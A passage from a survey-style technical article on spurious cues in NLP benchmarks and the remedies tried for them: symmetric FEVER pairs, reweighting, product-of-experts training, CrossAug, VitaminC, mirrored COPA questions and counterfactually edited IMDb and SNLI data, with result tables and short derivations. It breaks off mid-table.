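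Schuster and colleagues wrote new texts for 239 original pairs, 99 supported and 140 refuted, which gave 956 pairs in all. They left out the "not enough info" label because examples of it are easy to make. Two people then labeled a random 285 of the pairs, with "not enough info" as a third choice. Their labels matched the intended ones in 94% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Typos or small grammatical errors appeared in 2% of the new texts.

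Schuster and colleagues drew the original pairs from those in FEVER that NSMN had labeled correctly, because they wanted to measure the drop in accuracy on the new pairs, not to collect examples that were already hard. The original pairs were therefore not a random sample of FEVER.

### Which pairs the published scores cover

Three models trained on FEVER did much worse on the new test. The development scores are for supported and refuted claims only.

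| Model | FEVER development set | New test |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

The 58.7% that Schuster and colleagues' introduction gives as NSMN's accuracy on the symmetric test set almost certainly covers only the 717 new pairs, not all 956, which include 239 originals. The scores in their table appear under the heading "generated". The notes that accompany the data, *Symmetric evaluation set based on the FEVER (fact verification) dataset*, use the same heading and explain that each original pair has three new ones. The 58.7% can't cover only the 239 pairs in which both texts are new, because 140 correct answers would be 58.6% and 141 would be 59.0%.

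Leaving out the originals matters because the three remaining pairs are not balanced. The new claim c′ still appears with both labels, but the original claim c appears only once, with the opposite of its original label. Consider a model that looks only at the claim and gets a share a of the original pairs right. Out of three new pairs, it gets one of the two with c′ right, and it gets the one with c right only if it was wrong on the original. Its expected score is

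(1 + (1 − a)) / 3 = (2 − a) / 3.

With a = 0.8 this is 40%, and with a = 1 it is 33.3%. The published test is therefore reversed for claim cues, although the complete set of four is balanced. BERT's 58.3% is somewhat better than it looks, because a model that relied on the claim alone would have scored below 50%. BERT must therefore have made some use of the evidence.

The drop would also look smaller on the complete set. The 239 originals were chosen because NSMN got them right, and adding them to its roughly 421 correct answers on the new pairs gives 660 out of 956, or 69.0%. If BERT did as well on the originals as on the development set, its score would be about 65%.

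### Reweighting the training data

Writing new texts for the whole training set would have been too expensive, so Schuster and colleagues tried to weaken the cues by changing how much each existing example counts. Suppose 100 training claims contain "did not" and 83 of them are refuted. If each of the other 17 counted nearly ten times as much, together they would weigh as much as 166 claims, and refuted claims would make up a third of the total weight.

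The actual method has to do this for all phrases at once, since a claim contains several. Example i gets the weight 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ is positive. For each phrase j and label c, the bias bⱼᶜ is the share of the phrase's total weight that belongs to claims with that label. The method then chooses the weights that minimize

Σⱼ maxᶜ bⱼᶜ + λ‖α‖,

where the first term adds up every phrase's largest label share and the second keeps the weights from becoming extreme. During training, the model's error on each example is multiplied by the example's weight. This brought the refuted share of "did not" down from 0.83 to 0.35.

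BERT's score on the new pairs rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, and ESIM's from 55.9% to 59.3%. On the development set, where the cues still help, BERT fell from 86.2% to 84.6% and ESIM from 80.8% to 76.0%. BERT's drop may have been noise, because when Schuster and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, its average score rose from 57.5% to 61.6% on the new pairs but barely changed on the development set, from 85.9% to 86.0%.

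Reweighting can only give more weight to existing counterexamples, so, unlike adding new text, it cannot help when a phrase always appears with the same label.

### Later methods on the same test

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, replaced the counting of phrases with a second model that sees only the claim. In their "product of experts" method, the two models' probabilities are multiplied during training and rescaled to add up to one. Suppose there are two labels, the claim-only model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9, and the main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability is

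(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

If "refuted" is correct, the error is already small and the main model learns little from the example. If "supported" is correct, the error is large, and the main model has to use the evidence to reduce it. The claim-only model is discarded after training. This method raised BERT's score from 56.5% to 66.3%. A simpler variant, debiased focal loss, multiplies the main model's error by (1 − p)², where p is the claim-only model's probability for the correct label. It reached 64.0%.

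Both methods require knowing that the cues are in the claim. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) drops this requirement by replacing the claim-only model with a small, weak model. It reports a smaller gain, from 55.1% to 60.0%, and a fall from 85.6% to 82.0% on the development set. The weak model scored 43.1% on the new pairs. The formula above predicts a score below 50% for a model that relies heavily on the claim, though wrongly answering "not enough info" could also have lowered the score. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a more recent method, CLEVER, which subtracts a claim-only model's output from that of a model that combines claim and evidence.

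*CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021) generates new claims and evidence automatically. A language model trained on pairs of true and false claims rewrites a supported claim, for example changing the time a film took to shoot from "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days". The program then finds the words that changed and makes the same substitution in the evidence. Pairing the old and new claims with the old and new evidence gives three altered copies of the original example. If more than three words changed, the program leaves the evidence as it is, because longer substitutions often produce nonsense.

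Lee and colleagues also ran the earlier methods themselves, so their comparison is the cleanest. The scores are averages of five runs with BERT, and the baseline suggests that the test set again contained only the new pairs.

| Training | FEVER development set | Crossed test |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 86.2% | 58.8% |
| Reweighting | 85.6% | 61.9% |
| Product of experts | 86.5% | 65.3% |
| CrossAug, new claims only | 85.7% | 61.0% |
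| CrossAug, new evidence only | 85.9% | 67.1% |
| CrossAug, complete | 85.3% | 68.9% |

New evidence helped far more than new claims. With new evidence, the same claim appears with both labels, so the model has to use the evidence to predict the right one. A new claim paired only with the old evidence is always refuted, and if the program made it by inserting "not", it adds another example of the cue the method is supposed to remove.

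CrossAug's lead over the other methods may come partly from how it builds its copies. The substituted words match between claim and evidence in the supported pairs but not in the refuted pairs, so a model trained on the copies learns to look for matching words. That strategy also works on test groups like the one about Tim Roth. But on Fool Me Twice, a set of claims that players wrote in a game, product of experts beat CrossAug, 46.7% to 44.2%.

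### Training on contrasting evidence

VitaminC collects contrasting evidence on a large scale, mostly from real Wikipedia revisions. When an editor changes a fact, the old and new sentences are nearly identical but disagree. For *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021), annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found a factual change in 107,056. One edit raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Annotators wrote one claim that fits the old sentence (fewer than 5 million sold) and one that fits the new sentence (more than 5 million).

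This produced 325,724 pairs of claims and evidence. The 2019 crossing method produced another 163,180 from FEVER claims. A claim-only classifier scored 50% on the part from real edits, no better than always answering "supported". The team also asked annotators not to copy exact phrases and numbers from the evidence, because supporting sentences would otherwise share more words with the claim than refuting ones. A small difference in overlap remains in the finished dataset.

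The next table gives results for the smaller of two versions of ALBERT, a relative of BERT. The last column shows how often the model changed its verdict on a FEVER claim when it received contrasting evidence.

| Training data | FEVER | Crossed test | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 95.1% | 81.2% | 55.5% |
| FEVER and MultiNLI | 95.6% | 85.7% | 61.9% |
| VitaminC | 74.6% | 90.2% | 84.1% |
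| FEVER and VitaminC | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.9% |

Adding VitaminC to the FEVER training data raised the score on the crossed test by ten points and lowered the score on FEVER by less than one. Adding MultiNLI instead gave less than half that gain on the crossed test, so more data alone can't explain the improvement. Part of it may come from training on examples in the same format, since a third of VitaminC consists of crossed FEVER claims like those in the test.

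ALBERT's 81.2% before any remedy is far above the 58% that BERT got in 2019, mostly because the test is different. Schuster and colleagues had since released a second version, with new cases and separate development and test parts of 708 and 712 pairs. The ALBERT scores match the 712-pair test part exactly (81.18% is 578 of 712). Every claim in this version has both supporting and refuting evidence, so it apparently includes the original pairs again. BERT scored 74.8% on it in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020). Restoring the original pairs would explain only about 65%, so the new cases are probably easier too. Scores from the two versions should not be ranked together.

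Thorne and Vlachos also showed that a few crossed examples can change a model. After training BERT on FEVER, they trained it briefly on the 708 development pairs. This raised its score on the other crossed pairs from 74.8% to 87.1%, but lowered its accuracy on FEVER from 86.9% to 78.8%. With a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most for FEVER, accuracy on FEVER fell only to 82.2%, and the score on the crossed pairs was 85.1%. Mixing the 708 pairs into the whole training set avoided the loss on FEVER but raised the crossed-pair score to only 79.2%. Some of these gains may have little to do with evidence, because the crossed pairs never have the label "not enough info" and a model can improve just by learning to stop giving that answer.

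### Recent uses

For today's language models, prior knowledge is probably a bigger problem than cue phrases, because they have learned so much of Wikipedia. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 on claims without any evidence. The model answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half of them and gave a verdict on the rest. Crossed pairs would show whether such a model changes its verdict when the evidence contradicts what it learned in training, but no one seems to have published scores on them for a model from 2025 or 2026.

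Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, used 316 claims from the set to check that their method doesn't find patterns where there are none. A classifier that sees only the claim should fail on this task. Only 22 of the claims contain an explicit negation. Most differ from their partner in a noun or a date, such as "founded in 1971" and "founded in 1991".

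Two simple classifiers based on BERT's internal representations scored 0.425 and 0.402, below the chance level of 0.5. Konior and colleagues had divided the claims into five parts at random, training on four and testing on the fifth, which separates a claim from its partner four times out of five. A classifier trained to label "founded in 1971" as supported will tend to give "founded in 1991" the same label, which is wrong. The first classifier scored 0.357 on claims with a recognizable partner and 0.601 on the rest. A crossed set is balanced only as a whole, so anyone who divides it for training and testing has to keep each group together.

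Related claims can also make ordinary FEVER results look more certain than they are. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tests a fact-checking system on 100 FEVER claims that belong to only 43 families of variants, so it treats each family as a unit when estimating uncertainty. It also includes 100 claims from another dataset, AVeriTeC, where always answering "refuted" would score 66%. Crossing would also rule out that strategy, since each group of four pairs has two with each label.

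## New premises for the causal reasoning test COPA

Negating the claim worked for ARCT because crowdworkers had written each wrong warrant for the opposite claim. For most other multiple-choice tests, someone has to write a new context that makes the wrong answer right. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019), Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues had five people write such contexts for 500 questions from COPA, a test of causal reasoning. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do simple mental tasks but was reacting to involuntary cues from its handler.) The researchers added the new questions to the training data and left the test set unchanged.

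### Causes and effects in COPA

COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, has 1,000 questions about everyday events. Each gives a premise and two options, and asks either which option more plausibly caused the premise or which more plausibly resulted from it. In one question, a man broke his toe, and the possible causes are "He got a hole in his sock" and "He dropped a hammer on his foot".

Roemmele and Gordon (2024), two of the test's creators, explain in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* that the wrong option should be related to the premise in meaning or time, but not clearly as a cause or effect. This was meant to defeat programs that pick the option whose words most often occur near those of the premise, and at first it worked fairly well. *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012) lists five systems, based largely on such word counts, that scored between 58.8% and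 65.4%, while people score about 99%.

COPA's creators provided 500 questions for development, 500 for testing and none for training, because they wanted developers to find causal knowledge elsewhere. Researchers who fine-tune models on COPA use the development questions, which are the ones Kavumba and colleagues mirrored.

### Why a negated premise is not enough

If the premise were that the man did *not* break his toe, dropping a hammer on his foot would be a bad explanation, but a hole in his sock wouldn't explain it either. Someone forced to choose might pick the sock, but only by elimination.

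If P is the premise, A the correct option and B the wrong one, the author of a COPA question makes sure of two things:

A is a plausible cause of P

B is a less plausible cause of P

A negated premise would require the wrong option, B, to be a plausible cause of not-P. The label doesn't establish this, because it records only which option is more plausible for the original premise. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, point out that both options are meant to be at least slightly plausible. Nobody chose the wrong option with the negated premise in mind.

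Negating the premise works when the wrong option happens to be a reason for the opposite. Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*. A woman tolerated a friend's difficult behavior because she knew the friend was going through a hard time. The wrong option, that she felt the friend took advantage of her kindness, is a good reason for the mirrored premise, in which she "did not tolerate" the behavior anymore.

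In other cases the writers thought of a different event:

| | Premise | Correct cause | Wrong cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The woman hummed to herself. | She was in a good mood. | She was nervous. |
| Mirrored | The woman trembled. | She was nervous. | She was in a good mood. |

Nervousness might explain why the woman did not hum, but only weakly, since people usually aren't humming. It explains trembling very well. The word "a" occurs only in the option about her mood, so its productivity over the pair is one half.

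The writers were instructed to keep the new premise close to the old one in wording, length and style, and to avoid both words from the options and a direct association between the premise and its correct option. The last instruction must have been hard to follow, because trembling and nervousness are very closely associated.

To check the new questions, Kavumba and colleagues gave crowdworkers 100 original questions and 100 from the balanced set, with three workers per question. The majority answer was right for all 100 original questions and 97 of the new ones. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people, was 0.973 for the original questions and 0.798 for the new ones. With two equally common answers, this means two workers agreed about 99% of the time on the original questions and 90% on the new ones.

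One question with low agreement has the premise "I received someone's package in the mail". The correct effect is that I took it to the post office, but a reader who misses "someone's" will choose the other option, that the package triggered my curiosity. Questions like this do little harm in training, but in a test they would lower the score a good model could reach.

### Cues in the options

Kavumba and colleagues also ran a partial-input test. They trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on the options without the premises, and it averaged 59.6% on the test set over three runs. Random guessing on 500 questions rarely gets above 55%, so the options alone contain some clues to the correct answer.

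They then looked for single words that could be responsible. The table below lists the five words with the highest coverage in the training questions. The last column applies the formula from the first section. Where a word's productivity is below one half, the calculation is for choosing the option without that word.

| Word | Applicability | Productivity | Coverage | Score from the word alone |
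|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 57.5% | 21.2% | 51.6% |
| the | 85 | 38.8% | 17.0% | 51.9% |
| to | 82 | 40.2% | 16.4% | 51.6% |
| was | 55 | 61.8% | 11.0% | 51.3% |
| in | 47 | 55.3% | 9.4% | 50.5% |

None of these words alone helps a model much. "A" was in the correct option in 61 of 106 cases, and coin tosses would give an imbalance at least that large about one time in seven. RoBERTa's 59.6% is much better evidence of cues in the options. The model presumably combined many small cues, or learned which of two events is more likely to be an answer regardless of the premise.

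### Training on the mirrored questions

With the mirrored questions added, the training set had 1,000 questions, and each option was correct once and wrong once. The options alone therefore couldn't predict the label. The test set still had its cues, so Kavumba and colleagues split it into 190 "easy" questions, which RoBERTa had answered correctly from the options alone in all three runs, and 310 "hard" ones.

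The hard questions must contain some cues, although the paper describes them as having none. An average run of the options-only model got 59.6% of the 500 questions right, or 298. Subtracting the 190 easy questions leaves 108 correct answers on the 310 hard ones, or 35%. The cues that RoBERTa had learned therefore pointed to the wrong option in nearly two thirds of the hard questions. That makes the hard subset a reversed test, and a model that relies on these cues should do worse there than on questions without any.

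The scores below are averages of three runs. "Half" means a training set of 500 questions taken from the balanced 1,000, to match the size of the original training set.

| Model | Training questions | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | Balanced, half | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT | Balanced, full | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | Original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
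| RoBERTa | Balanced, half | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced, full | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

Training on the full balanced set closed the gap between easy and hard questions for both models. BERT lost nine points on the easy questions and gained 2.5 on the hard ones, while RoBERTa lost 2.7 and gained 3.7.

The full-size gains on the hard questions could come largely from having twice as much data. In the half-size control, which used the same amount of data as before, BERT gained only 0.9 points on those questions and RoBERTa 0.1, while the standard deviation between runs was about three points. Kavumba and colleagues count these differences as improvements, which seems too generous. The gap between easy and hard scores still narrowed, but mostly because the easy scores fell.

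The control may be too strict, though. Half of a mirrored set contains fewer distinct options than the original 500 questions, so the models saw less varied text. A fairer comparison would double the training set by adding ordinary new questions, but no one has written them.

The gains seem real. Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds per model and also found higher scores on the hard questions after balanced training. BERT went from 61.6% to 69.7%, RoBERTa from 83.1% to 87.0%, and two newer models, ALBERT and DeBERTa, gained one or two points. They didn't run a half-size control, so their results don't show where the gains come from.

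### What BERT learned

Kavumba and colleagues conclude that BERT "learns the task to a certain degree when forced to". BERT must have learned something about how premises and options fit together, because the options alone were no help after balanced training. But it apparently learned most of this without being forced, while the cues were still available. After training on the original data, it scored 71.9% on the hard questions, where relying on the cues alone would have given it about 35%.

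This may not amount to causal reasoning. The best of the earlier word-count systems, which did not train on COPA, scored 71.4%, only three points below BERT with balanced training. Kavumba and colleagues themselves say that associations are enough to answer much of COPA.

Han and Wang tested whether the models could tell causes from effects. The order of the premise and the option is the only information the models get about which one a question asks for. The premise comes first if the question asks for an effect and second if it asks for a cause. Han and Wang randomized this order. A model that uses the question should then do no better than chance on the half with the wrong order, so a normal score of 69.5% should fall to about 60%, but BERT scored 69.0%.

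They also built a new test in which one option is a cause of the premise and the other an effect. For "The accident was my fault", the options are "I felt guilty" and "I was absent-minded". This test also uses mirroring, but changes only the question. Each premise appears twice with the same options, once with a question about the cause and once with a question about the effect, so a model that ignores the question gets exactly half right.

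| Model | Original training | Balanced training | Original training with added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.5% | 51.1% | 64.1% |
| RoBERTa | 73.0% | 69.2% | 83.9% |
| ALBERT | 80.5% | 71.4% | 86.7% |
| DeBERTa | 72.3% | 69.8% | 86.3% |

BERT scored close to chance, with or without balanced training. It had learned which events belong together but hardly anything about which one causes the other. The other three models did worse after balanced training than after original training. Han and Wang suspect that seeing every pair of options twice, each time with a different premise, makes a model even more likely to pick the option that is more similar to the premise.

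The penalty in the last column is their remedy. During training, they also gave the model each question with cause and effect swapped. Neither option is then correct, so the model's scores for the two, z₀ and z₁, should be equal. The training loss becomes

0.99 × (usual loss) + 0.01 × (z₀ − z₁)².

This raised every model's score by at least six points on the new test and slightly on the original, without any new text.

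### RoBERTa's own gap

According to the abstract of the 2019 paper, RoBERTa "does not appear to rely on superficial cues", but the results section mentions "some reliance", which fits the data better. After training on the original COPA, RoBERTa scored 91.6% on the easy questions and 85.3% on the hard ones, a statistically significant difference.

In the abstract's defense, the easy questions may simply be easier. The word-count system that scored 71.4% had the same gap of 6.3 points (75.3% on easy questions, 69.0% on hard ones), though it had never trained on COPA's options. Kavumba and colleagues also measured how strongly each model's output responded to individual words. After balanced training, BERT responded less to some of the best cues, but RoBERTa showed no clear trend.

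A later experiment with fewer training questions is evidence against this defense. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) turned COPA questions into prompts and trained RoBERTa on 8 to 100 of them.

| Training questions | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.1% | 77.4% | 1.7 |
| 32 | 77.7% | 76.8% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 84.6% | 80.0% | 4.6 |

RoBERTa's gap between easy and hard questions was small with few training questions and grew with more, as one would expect if RoBERTa was learning cues from the training data. If the easy questions were simply easier for it, the gap should have been there from the start. RoBERTa relies on these cues, though less than BERT does.

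The 2021 study found the gap again, and tried to close it with far fewer mirrored questions. Its method, meta-learning, repeats two steps. The model first takes k ordinary training steps on original questions, and then its error on a few questions from the balanced set determines how to adjust the parameters θ it started from:

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − α∇L(θᵢ₋₁, original questions), for i = 1 to k

θ₀ ← θ₀ − β∇L(θₖ, balanced questions)

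Here L is the error, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α and β set the step sizes. Training thus favors learning from the original questions in a way that also works on balanced ones. It used 450 original questions and 100 balanced ones.

| Training of RoBERTa-large | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.4% | 90.5% | 83.9% |
| Balanced | 88.8% | 90.0% | 88.1% |
| Meta-learning | 90.8% | 92.6% | 89.7% |

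Meta-learning did best on both subsets, but these scores correspond exactly to whole numbers of questions, so they probably come from single runs. Meta-learning's lead over balanced training is ten questions out of 500, which is at most weak evidence that it works better, given how much the three runs differed in 2019.

### Options with shuffled words

Balanced training removes cues that are in the options alone. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda looked for cues that depend on the premise and an option together by shuffling the words within each option. For example, "She was certain she had the flu" became "She had was she the certain flu". RoBERTa still chose correctly 78% of the time on average, about ten points less than with unshuffled options and 18 points more than when it was given only the options.

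They conclude that 78% of COPA's questions contain joint cues, but this ignores lucky guesses. A model that uses cues to answer a share s of the questions correctly and guesses the rest scores s + (1 − s)/2 on average, which is 78% when s is 56%.

Shuffling the words may also leave legitimate evidence as well as cues. Most people would still connect "Foot his on hammer a dropped he" with a broken toe, because they know that a dropped hammer can break one. The result shows that COPA rarely requires a model to know who did what to whom. Mirrored questions have the same weakness, since the words in "she was nervous" suggest trembling in any order.

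### Negating text or writing a new context

BERT scored 74.5% on COPA after balanced training but performed at chance level on the mirrored warrants of ARCT. Kavumba and colleagues offer two plausible explanations for the difference. ARCT is harder, and BERT is known to be insensitive to negation, so it may have had trouble telling a claim from its negated partner. The scores are also not directly comparable, because Niven and Kao tested BERT on mirrored examples, while Kavumba and colleagues tested it on the original COPA questions.

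The insensitivity to negation does point to a difference between the methods. A negated partner differs from the original by only a word or so, and a model that misses that word will fail however well it understands the rest. A new premise describes a different event, which gives the model more to use. Failing such a pair is therefore stronger evidence against the model, but a pass is less convincing because a loose association between the new premise and its answer may be enough. New premises also take more work to write and must be checked to make sure each has a clear answer.

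Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, found new contexts in existing tests instead of writing them. They looked for pairs of questions where each question's right answer also appears, in the same or similar words, among the other's wrong options. If "the sun" answers one question and "the rain" answers the other, both questions can share these two options. They searched 7,611 commonsense questions and produced a test of 820 questions.

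Twelve language models ranked in nearly the same order on this test as on the full set, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.9. Balepur and Rudinger infer that the models' ranks did not come from cues in the options. This is a reasonable conclusion about ranks, but the order would also stay the same if all twelve models relied on such cues to a similar degree.

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) changes the question about a fixed set of events. For example, monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams, so the answer is "yes" if the question is whether it causes both, and "no" if the question is whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams. Wang and colleagues put one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set, which penalizes a model for giving similar questions the same answer. Kavumba and colleagues instead kept each pair together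 when they set aside questions for validation, so that the remaining training data stayed balanced.

COPA is now too easy to distinguish between good models. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.1% for Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, and the questions have been online for so long that many models have probably seen them. The balanced version is still in use, for instance in *PoETa v2* (2025), a collection of Portuguese tests for language models. The balanced version protects against cues only if the questions come from its training part, which contains the mirrored questions, because its test part is the original COPA.

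## Training on rewritten reviews and sentence pairs with flipped labels

The mirrored COPA questions served as training data, but there were only 500 of them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had already tried the idea on a larger scale, with film reviews and SNLI pairs, in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They paid crowdworkers to edit a text as little as possible until a different label became correct, then trained models on the original and edited versions together. They called the data "counterfactually augmented" because an edited review is meant to represent what the reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion.

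### One review and its edited version

The reviews came from IMDb, a film website, and each had the label "positive" or "negative". Two workers edited each review, with instructions to make the opposite label fit, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Kaushik and colleagues inspected every edit, rejected about 2%, and kept one edited version per review. This gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

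Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, print a short negative film review that they edited themselves under similar rules. The reviewer had high hopes for the film although it "got a bad review in the paper". The reviewer was "extremely tolerant", sat through all of it and "felt quite sick by the end". The positive version changes only "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy".

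| Words | In the negative version | In the positive version | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| film, hopes, paper | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| bad | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| tolerant, sick | Yes | No | 1 |
| amused, happy | No | Yes | 0 |

Every word that the editor left unchanged now appears once with each label, so it can't help a model predict the label. As with the crossed FEVER pairs, these cues cancel across the whole dataset. In the original reviews, "horror" was one of the strongest signs of a negative label and "romantic" was one of the strongest signs of a positive one. The edited reviews canceled both cues.

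The short review also has two unwanted effects. "Bad" loses its link to the negative label because here it describes the newspaper's review, not the film as it usually would. "Tolerant" keeps its link to that label although it is hardly a criticism. Such accidents partly even out in a large dataset. For example, "bad" remains a sign of a negative review because it was among the words that workers most often removed when they made a review positive.

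### Scores on original and edited reviews

The table gives accuracy in percent for three kinds of model. The support vector machine (SVM) is a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word, and the Bi-LSTM is an older type of neural network.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
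| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which have the same number of reviews. Replacing half of the original reviews with edited ones lowered BERT's score by 1.7 points on original text and raised it by 9.0 on edited text. The SVM's score fell by 1.4 points on original text and rose by 33 on edited text.

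An SVM trained only on original reviews got 51.0% of the edited ones right, but it wasn't guessing. A model that used only the words editors leave alone would give both versions of a review the same label. Since the edits flip the correct label, such a model would get 20% of the edited versions right if it got 80% of the originals right. The SVM must have used both the words editors leave alone and the words they change.

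In a kind of partial-input test, Kaushik and colleagues also trained the models on reviews with the edited passages deleted, so that the remaining text would fit either label. They then tested the models on complete original reviews. The SVM still scored 57.8% and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, but BERT scored only 49.2%.

Some of the high scores on edited text probably come from models learning how crowdworkers edit. With the same number of training reviews, the SVM did much better on edited text after training on edited text (91.2%) than on original text after training on original text (80.0%). The workers seem to have relied on a few obvious words, such as "great", "best" and "amazing". BERT could also tell edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time. A model that can do this can still use "horror" as a cue, because the word predicts a negative label in an original review and a positive one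 in an edited review.

### Edited sentence pairs

For SNLI, workers edited the premise and the hypothesis in separate tasks. Each original pair received two new premises and two new hypotheses, one for each of the other labels. Three other workers checked every new pair, and the researchers settled disagreements. About 9% of the data dropped out. The training set then had about 1,670 original pairs and 6,660 edited ones. These are BERT's scores:

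| Training pairs | Original test | New premises | New hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With new premises, BERT did ten points better after training on 8,300 mixed pairs than on half a million ordinary ones. But like the new FEVER pairs, this is a reversed test, because each original hypothesis appears there twice, with the two labels it did *not* have before. If a model that sees only the hypothesis was right about the original pair, it gets both new ones wrong, and if it was wrong, it gets one of the two right. With accuracy a on the original pairs, its expected score is

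(1 − a) / 2.

A hypothesis-only model trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0% on the original test and 15.4% with new premises, close to the 15.5% expected from its original score.

Training on the mixed pairs lowered the hypothesis-only score on the original test to 44.0%, still well above the 34.7% from always guessing the most common label. The new hypotheses are a likely reason for the remaining gap. Each original hypothesis appears three times in the mixed training set, once with each label, so its words don't help predict the label. But each new hypothesis appears only once, with the label its writer was aiming for, so the writer's habits can reintroduce cues.

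### No gain over ordinary SNLI data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on edited pairs also improves a model's performance on text from elsewhere. They trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 mixed pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals from the mixed set. They then tested it on MultiNLI, whose premises come from ten sources of text, whereas SNLI's are photo captions.

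The mixed pairs gave better results than the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than the same number of ordinary pairs. The results were similar on most of a set of specially designed difficult examples. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct answer. On this test, the mixed pairs gave worse results than even the 1,700 originals, so adding edited examples hurt performance.

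Huang and colleagues suggest that the mixed pairs' lower variety might explain this. The ordinary pairs contained 60,200 different four-word sequences and the mixed pairs only 42,500, since an edited sentence repeats most of the original. The researchers also cite an estimate that editing a sentence takes about as long as writing a new one, so they saw no obvious reason to pay people for edits as training data.

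### Joshi and He's explanation

A lack of variety in the edits may be a more serious problem than a lack of variety in the text. In an example from Joshi and He (2021), *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. An editor makes the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word now appears with both labels, so a simple word-counting model gives all of them a weight of zero. This includes "two", although changing it to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false. Editing therefore cancels useful evidence that the editor happened not to change, along with the misleading cues.

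Joshi and He make the argument precise with a linear model. The label is +1 or −1. Each example has robust features, which always relate to the label in the same way, and spurious features, whose relation to it can change. Every feature varies around a mean of μ for one label and −μ for the other, with variance 1. The means of the robust features form a vector of length 1, and so do those of the spurious features. An edit moves some or all of the robust features to the other label's mean. Let a be the squared length of the edited part of the robust vector, so that a = 1 if editors change every robust feature. Fitting the model by least squares gives each feature a weight proportional to its own mean μ:

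| Training data | Edited robust features | Unedited robust features | Spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | μ/3 | μ/3 | μ/3 |
| Complete edits | μ/2 | None left | 0 |
| Partial edits | μ/(1 + a) | 0 | 0 |

Partial edits make an unedited robust feature look exactly like a spurious one. To compare the errors, take new data in which the spurious features are pure noise, and measure the average squared difference from the predictions of the model with complete edits. It is 1/6 without edits and

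(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

with partial ones. By this calculation, partial edits are worse than none if a is below 1/2. Joshi and He put the threshold higher, at about 0.77, which would make the problem more common.

Real sentences don't come with a list of robust features, so they sorted the edits of SNLI pairs by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with training on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy on different types of edits:

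| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Quantifier changed | Negation changed |
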